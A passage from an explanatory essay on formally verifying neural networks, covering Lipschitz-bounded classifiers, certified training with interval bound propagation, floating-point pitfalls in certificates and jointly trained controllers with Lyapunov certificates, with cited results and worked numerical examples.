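The right-hand side is the certified radius. If L = 1 and the top two scores are 2.0 and 0.6, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is 1.4 / 1.414, or about 0.99. This is the smallest distance at which the top score could fall by 0.7 and the second rise by 0.7, making both 1.3. Labels with lower scores would need a larger change in the input to match the top score.

Calculating the radius takes only one run of the network, while a complete verifier may have to split the problem into exponentially many cases. But a large margin is little evidence of robustness without a known L. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same photograph. An ordinary one had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the photograph removed it. One with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

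The certificate shows that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. A small L doesn't ensure a large radius, because a network with random weights may give every label nearly the same score. Developers therefore reward large margins during training. Brau and colleagues warn that a network trained without this reward may be "certifiable but useless".

### How accurate are these networks?

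Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen size. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, set new records on several standard sets of photographs:

| Photographs | Weights | Labelled correctly | Also certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% at radius 36/255, 55.8% at 108/255 |
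| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% at radius 36/255, 28.3% at 108/255 |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% at radius 36/255 |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% at radius 1 |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 brightness values, each on a scale with 255 steps. The smallest radius covers a change of at most 36 steps in one value, or about two-thirds of a step in every value.

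The results are improving. The best earlier network of this kind in Hu and colleagues' comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% on ImageNet at radius 1, and their own networks kept improving as they made them wider. But ordinary classifiers label well over 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so the guarantee still comes with a large loss of accuracy.

The constraint may not be the whole reason. Brau and colleagues describe proofs that some architectures with L = 1 can approximate every single-output function with L = 1. But as with monotone networks, these proofs don't show that a network of practical size can do this, or that training will find the right weights.

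Attention is a more serious obstacle for language models because it has no Lipschitz constant. It compares positions in the text by multiplying together numbers that each depend on the input. The simplest such product, x × x, changes faster as x grows, so no single L covers every x. Researchers have designed replacements for attention that do have a constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of the best image networks. Hu and colleagues avoided attention and used fixed shifts to move information around the image.

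According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), Lipschitz certificates work best for the kind of distance used here. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, researchers often train networks to suit another method, interval bounds.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Proofs about Lipschitz constants assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this can make a certificate false, using a certifier that Murray and two colleagues had formally verified. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search of the certified test images at the radii people use found none.

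Murray then altered the weights of a network that classifies handwritten digits, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and making the next layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two steps nearly cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. On a real computer, adding such a large number rounds away the last digits of small ones. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network labelled differently.

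An architecture with L = 1 has the same weakness, since its proof covers all weights only if the arithmetic is exact. To address this, Murray calculates how much rounding error a particular set of weights can cause and requires a larger margin to allow for it. Murray had a computer check the theory behind this calculation, but not the program that performs it.

### Logic and composition

Some researchers have tried to build richer properties into architectures. Nye (2025), in *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, starts from a set of logical laws and derives a network that should obey them. The worked example is the logic of "and", "or" and "not", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit for "and" computes

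σ(β × (x + y − 1.5)),

where β determines how sharply the unit switches. With β = 10, it outputs 0.993 when both inputs are 1 and 0.007 when only one is.

Nye writes that the construction makes logical violations "mathematically impossible", but for most laws this is true only in the limit as β goes to infinity. For example, "not (x and y)" should equal "(not x) or (not y)", so both should be 0 when x and y are 1. With β = 10, one comes to about 0.00005 and the other to about 0.007. The difference is small and shrinks quickly as β rises, but a very large β makes training unstable.

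The guarantee also holds only for some settings of the weights. For "x and y" to equal "y and x", for example, the unit must give both inputs the same weight. Other laws impose more complicated equations, and training needs a special procedure to keep the weights consistent with all of them. Nye's proofs are on paper and haven't been machine-checked. Nye reports no experiments and leaves practical training for future work.

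Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, guarantees a property that holds for every setting of the weights. The network reads a string of letters and draws a curve. In one test, a and b stand for trips around two circles that touch at a point, so "ab" means going round the first circle and then the second. Each letter has its own small network, which draws one piece of the curve, and a fixed step joins the pieces in order. The curve for any two strings joined together is therefore the curve for the first followed by the curve for the second, however long the strings are. "Functorial" is a mathematical term for preserving how parts combine in this way.

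Sargsyan proved this in Cubical Agda, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). The program also checked the proof that no network can have this property if it mixes information between all the letters. It did not check the step that applies this result to attention, and that step has a gap. Sargsyan claims that a network with attention cannot satisfy the joining rule and also give equivalent words the same drawing, whatever its weights. But if the weights that determine what attention passes on are all zero, nothing gets mixed, and a network that draws just the starting point for every letter satisfies both rules.

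The experiments are tiny, covering three shapes with 6 or 16 training words of at most two letters, and the new networks have fewer than 200,000 weights. On ten-letter words about the two circles, Sargsyan's network drew every piece on the correct circle, while a transformer did so for only 14% of pieces. But the new network's average error per letter rose from 0.002 for two-letter words to 0.054 for ten-letter ones, although in theory it should stay constant. The program reduces every finished drawing to 64 points, a step the proof doesn't cover. Long words therefore get fewer points per letter, which probably explains the increase in error.

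On the third shape, a Klein bottle, one trip around b reverses the direction of a. Drawing each letter separately doesn't account for the reversal, so the network made large errors on words that mixed the two letters, even though its guarantee held. Adding a part that learned to handle the reversal cut the error by 46%. Sargsyan has not yet formalised that part in the proof assistant.

### What training cannot affect

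A property that holds for all weights holds before training, when the weights are random, and after training on mislabelled photographs, so it cannot be used to tell a good network from a bad one. Rice's theorem covers only non-trivial properties. It does not rule out an all-weights guarantee because every network in the chosen class has the guaranteed property, which makes the property trivial within that class.

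This severely limits what an architecture can guarantee. If a language model can produce any text given suitable weights, then some weights make it reveal a given secret, so its architecture cannot guarantee that it never will. A developer could rule out a forbidden command by giving the system no way to send it, but this only suits commands that should never be sent. To enforce a rule such as "send it only when the operator has approved", the developer needs something else, such as a filter outside the network.

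The developer could try to restrict the architecture until only good settings of the weights remain. This is possible for addition, but the result is the method taught in school, written as a program with nothing left to train. Nobody knows how to do the same for recognising pedestrians. Nye's networks involve a version of this trade-off, because they can compute only what their logical theory can express.

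Still, ruling out one kind of failure can be worthwhile. Nye compares the guarantee to strong typing in programming languages, which can stop errors such as adding a number to a piece of text. A program that passes the type checker can still calculate somebody's tax wrongly, but programmers value the check because it removes a common kind of mistake. Similarly, if a medical pump's architecture limits it to 10 units an hour, no corrupted dataset or failed training run can make it deliver 50. It could still deliver 10 to a patient who needs 1. The guarantee is more valuable when more of the danger lies outside the permitted range.

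An all-weights property can also make it easier to prove something that training does affect. For the certified radius, L comes from the architecture and the margin comes from training, so running the network once completes the proof. Similarly, to prove that a monotone network never outputs more than 10 while each input stays within its own range, it is enough to run the network once with every input at its highest value.

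Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) apply this idea to large systems in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. They train a monotone network to serve as a barrier certificate, a function that is low in every starting state and high in every unsafe one. If the function never rises past a fixed limit as the system runs, the system never becomes unsafe. Most settings of the weights don't give a valid certificate, so training has to find one and may fail. But because the network is monotone, a finite number of checks can show whether a candidate is valid. Alavi and colleagues certified a simulated traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659.

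The method requires the system itself to be monotone, meaning that raising any part of its state never lowers any part of a later state. It also requires that raising any part of an unsafe state never makes it safe. Both conditions can be reasonable for traffic, where the state records how crowded each road is. For text, it is much harder to define what makes one sentence higher than another.

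## Can training be steered towards networks that are easy to verify?

An architecture alone can guarantee only what holds for every setting of the weights. To guarantee more, a developer can keep an ordinary architecture and change what gradient descent minimises. The usual error measure gives two networks the same score if they have the same outputs, even if only one of them has a short proof of the wanted property. Certified training distinguishes between them by running a fast verifier during training and penalising the network when the verifier cannot prove the property on the training data.

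Nearly all of this work concerns the requirement that small changes to a picture never change its label. The limit ε on the size of these changes, here called the radius, applies to each brightness value separately, so these radii can't be compared with the distances in the results for Lipschitz networks.

### Pushing intervals through a network

The fast verifier is usually interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places at the core of all recent leading methods. IBP works out a lowest and a highest value for each number inside the network:

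1. Each pixel starts with a range, from ε below its actual value to ε above.
2. For a weighted sum, the middle of the new range is the same weighted sum of the old middles. The new half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight without the sign.
3. For a ReLU unit, the new range runs from the ReLU of the old low end to the ReLU of the old high end.
4. The last layer gives a range for each wrong label's lead over the right one. If all these ranges lie below zero, no permitted change to the picture can change the label.

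Suppose a lies between 0 and 1, and b between 1 and 2. The range of 2a − 3b has midpoint 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 1.5 = −3.5 and half-width 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so 2a − 3b lies between −6 and −1. A ReLU unit that receives this value always outputs zero.

All this takes about as long as running the network twice. IBP is sound, but it misses many true properties because it keeps no record of how the numbers depend on one another. Take a network that computes

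ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so IBP concludes that the sum lies between 0 and 2. In fact one of the two units is always off, and the sum never exceeds 1. If the specification sets a limit of 1.5, the network meets it and IBP cannot prove it.

A complete verifier would finish the proof by splitting the range at x = 0, but a large network needs many more splits. Certified training instead keeps the rough method and trains the network until that method is precise enough for the proof.

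### Training on the bound

Training needs a single number to lower. For a classifier with two labels, the usual error measure is

ln(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the right label's lead over the wrong one. If the lead is 2, the error is about 0.13. Suppose IBP can prove only that the lead stays above −1 for every permitted change to the picture. Putting −1 into the same formula gives about 1.31. No permitted change can cause a larger error than this, so it is an upper bound on the worst case.

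Gradient descent then lowers the bound on the error, 1.31, instead of the error on the picture itself, 0.13. It can do so by increasing the lead on the picture itself or by narrowing the range around it. IBP certifies the picture once the proven lead is above zero. At a proven lead of 0.5, for example, the bound on the error is 0.47.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) consists of simple arithmetic, so training can use the gradient of its bounds with respect to each weight, just as it uses the gradient of the ordinary error. Developers usually start with ε, the allowed change to the input, at 0 and increase it slowly, because in an untrained network the ranges IBP computes grow too wide for stable training.

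### What this does to the weights

IBP can overestimate how much a network's output varies, as a small example shows. A network with two hidden units and no activation functions computes px and qx and outputs their sum, (p + q)x. If p = 3 and q = −1, the output is 2x, so when x varies by up to 0.1 in either direction, the output varies by up to 0.2. IBP adds the sizes of the weights and gets (3 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.4, twice the true figure.

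With p = 1 and q = 1, the output is still 2x, but IBP's answer is exact. Ordinary training doesn't push the weights towards these values, since its error depends only on p + q. Suppose we add a penalty on the width that IBP calculates, |p| + |q|. Starting from p = 3 and q = −1, the penalty's slope is +1 for p and −1 for q, so each step of size 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 and raises q by 0.1. After ten steps, the weights are 2 and 0. The output has stayed at 2x throughout, and IBP is now exact.

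Any further narrowing would require p + q to drop below 2. The network would then no longer fit its data, so from that point on the penalty reduces accuracy.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out when IBP is exact for two-layer networks without activation functions. For each input and output, every route between them through the hidden units must push the output in the same direction. Networks with no negative weights always satisfy this condition, but it severely restricts other networks. With ten inputs and ten outputs, there are 100 input-output pairs, and in each pair raising the input could raise or lower the output. If every weight is non-zero, a designer can freely choose the direction for at most 19 of these pairs.

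Mao and colleagues also defined tightness as the width of the narrowest correct range divided by the width that IBP calculates. In the example, it rose from 0.5 to 1. With random starting weights, a 500-unit layer has a tightness of about 0.056, and tightness falls exponentially as layers are added. They proved that, under certain conditions, IBP training increases tightness in networks without activation functions, then measured tightness in ordinary ReLU networks.

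The table below gives their results for a four-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The first row is adversarial training, which searches for a harmful change to each picture and trains on the changed picture, without calculating bounds. IBP-R adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training, and SABR is a compromise between adversarial training and IBP. The accuracies for IBP-R come from earlier work.

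| Training | Radius | Tightness | Labelled correctly | Also certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
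| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

The same architecture and photographs can therefore produce networks whose tightness differs by a factor of several hundred, depending on the error measure. But the tightest networks are the least accurate, and at the smaller radius they don't have the most certificates. After training, a complete verifier checked the networks and made up for loose intervals by splitting, so a network only has to be regular enough for that verifier to finish in time.

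### Fewer units to split

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) presented an earlier method designed for complete verifiers. They tried to reduce the number of unstable units, which are those that a permitted change to the input can switch on or off, because a verifier has to split them. A network with 1,000 units, 100 of them unstable, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 units, all unstable.

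They estimated a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input of each unit and added this penalty to the error:

−tanh(1 + l × u).

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If the limits are 1 and 2, the unit is always on and the penalty is about −1. If they are −2 and 1, the unit might be on or off and the penalty is about 0.76. Gradient descent therefore pushes the limits towards the same sign.

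Simpler measures had already made verification much easier. For an adversarially trained network that reads handwritten digits, the verifier could prove robustness for only 19% of the images tested, with a limit of an hour per image. After Xiao and colleagues encouraged small weights and set the smallest to zero, it could prove robustness for 89% with a limit of two minutes, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. Adding the stability penalty made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

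On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the penalty raised the share of photographs proven robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The share that survived a strong attack also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%. The true share of robust photographs lies between the proven share and the share that survives attack, so it was between 7% and 31% before the change and between 20% and 27% after it. The penalty therefore clearly made the network easier to verify, but may not have made it more robust.

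Xiao and colleagues call this co-design. The seL4 team chose each change to their kernel themselves, but here the developers specify what makes proofs hard, and gradient descent finds the changes to the network.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training on interval bound propagation (IBP) alone prepares the network for a worst case that may be much worse than anything that can happen. Training on attacks alone can underestimate the worst case, because an attack may miss the most harmful change. De Palma notes that networks trained on attacks resist known attacks well, but that verifiers fail to certify them in a reasonable time. The leading methods now combine IBP with attacks.

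SABR first uses an attack to find a harmful change. It then draws a small box around that point, inside the full range of permitted changes, and runs IBP only on that box. If the full radius is 8/255 and the box is 40% of full size, IBP covers a radius of 3.2/255. The intervals stay narrower, and training still concentrates on the region where the network is weakest.

MTL-IBP calculates both errors and takes a weighted average:

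α × (error bound from IBP) + (1 − α) × (error under attack).

Setting α to 1 gives pure IBP training, and setting it to 0 gives adversarial training. If the IBP bound is 1.31, the error under attack is 0.30 and α is 0.1, the network trains on an error of about 0.40.

Neither number is an upper limit on the worst case, so a low training error doesn't prove anything about it. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the finished network and issues the certificates. Although the proof comes after training, the developers trained the network to make that proof easier, so this differs from the after-the-fact verification that Tegmark, Omohundro and others distrust.

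### How accurate are the results?

Researchers have usually compared these methods by publishing one result for each, although every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared the whole range of trade-offs. For each method and benchmark, an automated search tried 300 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the training radius and the value of α. The search trained the same type of seven-layer network with each combination and scored it with verifiers that need little compute. The researchers then ran α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP, on the best networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

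They tested four methods, three of which are described above. The fourth, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals inside the network and a more precise method for the final output. Tiny ImageNet has 200 labels, so random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. Each cell below gives the percentage of images labelled correctly, then the percentage both labelled correctly and certified, for the listed setting with the highest certified accuracy.

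| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, radius 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

The newer methods are clearly better at the small radii. At 8/255, all four methods are within about a percentage point of one another in certified accuracy, and the oldest is narrowly ahead. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives 32.0% as the best certified accuracy at this radius, for a network that labelled 49.5% of the photographs correctly. The best figure has risen by about three points in the seven years since. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

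Even these figures are too high. The researchers followed the field's common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings, the results were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on. Choosing settings on the test images inflates the estimate of how many new images would receive a certificate, but each certificate remains valid.

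Ordinary networks do far better on the same photographs. Mirman, Baader and Vechev noted in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that the best already labelled more than 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly. A certified network at radius 8/255 mislabels nearly half of the photographs even when they are unaltered.

Provability accounts for only part of that gap, because training for robustness also lowers accuracy and the certified networks are small. The four-layer network that Mao and colleagues studied allows a fairer comparison. Adversarial training gave 81.2% accuracy at radius 2/255, and the most accurate certified method in the table gave 78.2%. At 8/255 the figures were 69.3% and 51.4%. Making robustness provable therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 points at the smaller radius and 18 at the larger one.

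On an easier task, training for verifiability sacrifices little accuracy. For handwritten digits, IBP training gave 98.5% accuracy, and 94.0% certified accuracy even when each pixel's brightness could change by up to 30% of its full range.

Networks trained this way also still take a lot of computing to verify. Kaulen and colleagues used 1,585 hours of computing to prove what they could about the best SABR network at radius 2/255, and 1,311 hours for the best MTL-IBP network. Cutting the time limit to 100 seconds per image reduced these totals to 227 and 208 hours and did not change how the settings compared. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that can be handled by verifiers that need little computing, instead of allowing more time for difficult images.

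### Do intervals themselves cause the loss?

In theory, accurate networks with good interval bounds always exist, so the low accuracy does not mean that there are none. Baader and colleagues proved that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired, and IBP's range for every box of inputs is just as close to the true range. Every accurate classifier therefore has an almost identical counterpart that IBP can certify nearly as well as a complete verifier could certify the original.

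Their construction relies on capping. The network from the earlier example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), can be given a cap of 1:

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)).

For x between −1 and 1, this gives the same outputs as before. IBP still bounds the sum of the two inner units between 0 and 2, so the outer unit receives between −1 and 1 and outputs between 0 and 1. The result is also between 0 and 1, which proves that it stays within the limit of 1.5. Baader and colleagues cut a function into thin horizontal slices and cap each one, so no slice can add more than its own height to the range.

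The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to build such networks. The slices consist of small bumps on a grid over all possible inputs. For CIFAR-10 photographs, a grid with just two positions for each brightness value would have 2^3072 points. Baader and colleagues leave open how large a network has to be and whether gradient descent can find it.

Mirman and colleagues, however, proved a limit on what IBP can certify. Their example has three data points, at −2, 0 and 2. A network should give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0, and IBP should certify each label at every radius below 1. The output must then be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it is zero at −1 and 1. They showed that when a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the IBP range for some interval strictly between them includes that output. The IBP range for some interval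 strictly between −1 and 1 therefore includes zero, so IBP cannot certify that the output is positive there, even though it is positive throughout the interval.

The two theorems are compatible because the second applies only when certificates must extend right up to the boundary. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, the first theorem guarantees that a network that works exists. The limits are stricter for networks with one hidden layer. If points with alternating labels are 2 apart and the radius is 0.5, no such network can have IBP certificates for nine or more of them, however many units it has. Ordinary one-hidden-layer networks can be robust on any number of such points, but IBP cannot prove it.

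More precise bounds also have limits. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, report that no ReLU network for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has exact IBP ranges for every interval of inputs. Methods that bound each unit with sloping lines can give exact ranges for this function, but no network makes them exact for the larger of two numbers, max(x, y). This is surprising because max is monotone, so evaluating it once at the largest inputs gives its highest value.

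These theorems rule out perfect bounds but allow nearly perfect ones, so they don't explain why certified networks mislabel so many photographs. A more likely cause is that good weights are hard to find.

### Why better bounds can train worse networks

Training could use a more precise verifier than IBP, so that loose bounds add less to the network's loss. With a perfect training procedure, this could not hurt. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) proves that if one method's bounds are always tighter than another's, the best possible network for the tighter method has at least as many certificates.

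Gradient descent gives the opposite result. In one experiment, the same handwriting-recognition network was trained with several methods at a perturbation radius of 0.3. IBP, which has the loosest bounds, reached 86.8% certified accuracy. hBox, whose bounds are never looser than IBP's, reached 83.7%, and two much more precise methods, CROWN and DeepZ, reached about 70%.

This is partly because some precise methods make the error jump. When a ReLU unit might be on or off, CROWN uses one of two straight lines as a lower bound on its output. It chooses the line by comparing the two ends of the input range. If the input lies between −1 and 0.99, it uses the constant 0. If the input lies between −1 and 1.01, it uses the input itself, which can be as low as −1. A tiny change in one weight can therefore move the lower bound from 0 to −1. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights,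 which doesn't reflect the jump.

DeepZ has no such jumps, but its bounds depend on the weights in a more complicated way, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the bounds one training step later. IBP avoids both problems. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the more precise methods and found that improving one of these features often made another worse.

It is easier to steer training towards verifiable networks with a crude proof method than with a strong one. Developers therefore train with a crude method, interval bounds, and check the finished network with a stronger one, but gradient descent still limits which provable networks they can reach.

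### Text of any length

Most certified training deals with images of a fixed size. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, extended it to small models that read text piece by piece with a fixed-size memory. They wanted certificates that hold no matter how much altered text comes before the document the model has to classify.

In the simplest case, the memory h changes at each step to

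a × h + (new input),

where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5 and an attacker can shift each new input by up to 0.1, the total effect on the memory is at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2. IBP gives the same limit, so here the length of the text adds no looseness of its own.

Other designs rotate the memory as they update it, and IBP can then fail completely. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, the memory shrinks by about 15% at each step while the interval around it grows by 20%. After enough steps, the interval includes almost any value, even though the attack's true effect stays small.

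Two kinds of model were trained with a penalty that covers any number of repetitions of a passage, with each copy altered differently. On one task, small models based on a design called minGRU stayed above 80% accuracy in every run and kept nearly as many certificates as they had for the document alone. Models based on Mamba, a better-known design, fell below 78% accuracy in two of three runs.

The successful models have short memories. Xie and Alanwar could detect no trace of a document in them after another 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). A short memory makes it easier to prove that distant text has little effect on a model, but many uses of language models depend on retaining that text.

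### What the developer has constructed

Certified training comes closer to the strong reading of the by-construction reply than ordinary training does. The developers state the specification before training and include it in the error measure. For each certified image, a checker can recompute the layer-by-layer bounds that show why the network meets the specification.

Developers don't pick the individual weights, but choosing the error measure gives them some power to avoid networks that are hard to prove things about. For this property, the resulting networks are not effectively arbitrary, because training has favoured those that are easier to verify within the class that the hardness theorem covers.

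The developers have much less control than Dijkstra, who could see from a failed proof exactly what to change. When certified training leaves two-thirds of the photographs without a certificate, the developers can't tell from the bounds what to change. They can adjust α or the radius, train again and count the certificates. They also have to run the verifier on each new picture, since the proofs for the old ones don't cover it.

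A region of inputs around one photograph is easy to define and small enough for the bounds to be useful. To train a language model never to reveal a secret, developers would need regions that cover every text anyone might type, and bounds that stay narrow across all of them. The certified networks in these studies have a handful of layers, and the best of them is certified on about 35% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255.

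## Can a proof be built while the network is trained?

Certified training makes a network's properties easier to prove, but a verifier still constructs each proof after training ends. Dijkstra wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, so that they could change either to suit the other. The closest counterpart for neural networks comes from control engineering, where researchers train a network alongside a second network that serves as its certificate. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do something similar for the largest AI models, but it has given up on proofs and aims for well-founded estimates.

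### A controller and its certificate

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a balancing pole, and chooses an action. A common specification is stability, meaning that the machine returns to a target state from anywhere in some region around it. Simulations can't prove this, because there are infinitely many starting states and any run could fail after the simulation ends.

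Engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function, V, which gives every state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. It has to meet three conditions:

- V is zero at the target.
- V is above zero at every other state in the region.
- Every step of the system lowers V, except at the target.

If V is also continuous, every run that stays in the region approaches the target. The conditions concern a single step from each state, so checking them doesn't require following a whole run.

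Suppose the state is one number, x, with a target of 0. Without control, x grows by 20% at each step. The controller subtracts kx, but its motor can move x by at most 1 per step. Within that limit, the next state is (1.2 − k)x. Let V = x².

If training starts with k = 0.1, the state moves from 1 to 1.1, and V rises from 1 to 1.21, so x = 1 is a counterexample. The slope of (1.2 − k)² is −2(1.2 − k), which is −2.2 at k = 0.1. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore raises k to 0.32. The state now moves from 1 to 0.88, and V falls from 1 to about 0.77.

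V falls by the same proportion from all other x up to 3.125, where the motor reaches its limit. Above that, the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. By symmetry, V falls at every state between −5 and 5 except the target. A run that starts in this range can't leave it, because V would have to rise. This range is the region of attraction, the set of states from which the system returns to its target. From 6, the state moves to 6.2 whatever k is, because the motor is already at its limit.

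The same V can serve as a barrier certificate, the kind of function that Alavi and colleagues trained for traffic networks. If every run starts between −2 and 2 and states beyond 4 are unsafe, V is at most 4 at the start and above 16 in every unsafe state. Since V never rises, the system never becomes unsafe. A barrier certificate doesn't have to fall to zero, so it is often easier to find than a Lyapunov function.

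### Training on counterexamples

For harder systems, researchers use neural networks for both the controller and V. *PolarNet* (2026) describes the scheme that most of this work follows. With a formal verifier at the end, it has four steps:

1. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a collection of sample states.
2. A search looks for new states that violate the conditions.
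3. The training program adds those states to the collection and returns to step 1.
4. When the search stops finding violations, the verifier tries to prove the conditions for every state in the region.

The search often uses gradients too, starting from some state and moving it in the direction that makes V rise most over the next step. This is fast but can miss violations. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends its first stage of training when fewer than 1% of the states it checks violate the condition and the store of counterexamples has stopped growing. That is a good test result but not a proof, so the verifier in step 4 is essential.

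This loop is closer to how Dijkstra worked than certified training is, because a failed proof can produce a particular state where a condition fails. The failure may mean that the controller is bad, or that it is good but V is the wrong certificate for it. Gradient descent can change both the controller and V, much as the seL4 team could change their kernel to suit the proof.

Training both networks from random weights often fails, according to *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026). Its method therefore starts by training the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a classical controller that engineers calculate from a simplified version of the system. It then trains V for that controller, and finally trains the two together. So the controller starts from a design that works, at least close to the target, for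 a reason engineers understand.

Some researchers build part of the certificate into the architecture, so less has to be learned and verified. PolarNet's architecture gives V a single lowest point and no other dips where a run could appear to settle. In 2019, Kolter and Manek trained a network to predict how a system moves, with a built-in correction that always makes V fall. This was possible because they could change the predicted motion, whereas a controller can't change the physics of the system it controls. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) adapts the idea to controllers for known systems by training with a corrected stand-in for the real motion.

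### How large are these systems?

The systems are small. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) stabilises the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables. The controller and V each have one hidden layer of 80 units. The solver dReal confirmed that the conditions hold throughout the region it was given. Its tolerance of 0.0001 can make it reject a valid certificate but not approve a false one.

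The controller networks in VNN-COMP 2025 were similarly small. Verifiers commonly cut a region into boxes to verify it. With ten slices per variable, three variables give 1,000 boxes, six give a million and twenty give 10^20. A verifier can use larger boxes where V falls steeply, but the number of boxes still tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Alavi and colleagues reached 1,000 variables only because their traffic system was monotone.

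Verification is getting faster. Earlier work on systems that move continuously relied on general-purpose solvers such as dReal. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) extended α,β-CROWN to bound how fast V changes as the system moves, which let them avoid much of the slow splitting. In Kaulen and colleagues' competition report, the α,β-CROWN team describes a way of discarding parts of a problem early, which cut the total time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

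Close to the target, V and its rate of change are both almost zero, so a verifier with slightly loose bounds can't confirm that V is falling. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) therefore checks only states where V lies between two limits, c₁ and c₂. If V is x² and the limits are 0.01 and 25, this proves that the state comes within 0.1 of the target, but not that it reaches it.

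The proof is also about equations that describe the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. *Neural-NPV Control* partly addresses this by covering a range of values for the system's parameters, which could include the weight of a drone's load. A proof about hand-written control software would depend on the same equations.

For small controllers, this satisfies the strong reading of the by-construction reply. The network is trained to meet a specification, and V provides the reason it does. Gradient descent finds both the network and V, but a sound verifier can check the result without relying on the training.

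Nobody knows how to write a Lyapunov function for a language model, because a conversation has no clear target state comparable to a pole being upright. A pole's state is also only a few numbers, whereas a large model would have far too many variables for today's verifiers.

### Explanations that are not proofs

ARC supported the work by Gross and colleagues that turned explanations of small transformers into proofs. But ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof must assume that a network's small deviations combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues met the same obstacle. Mathematicians have similar trouble proving that something lacks a pattern. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although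 nobody has found a reason to doubt it.

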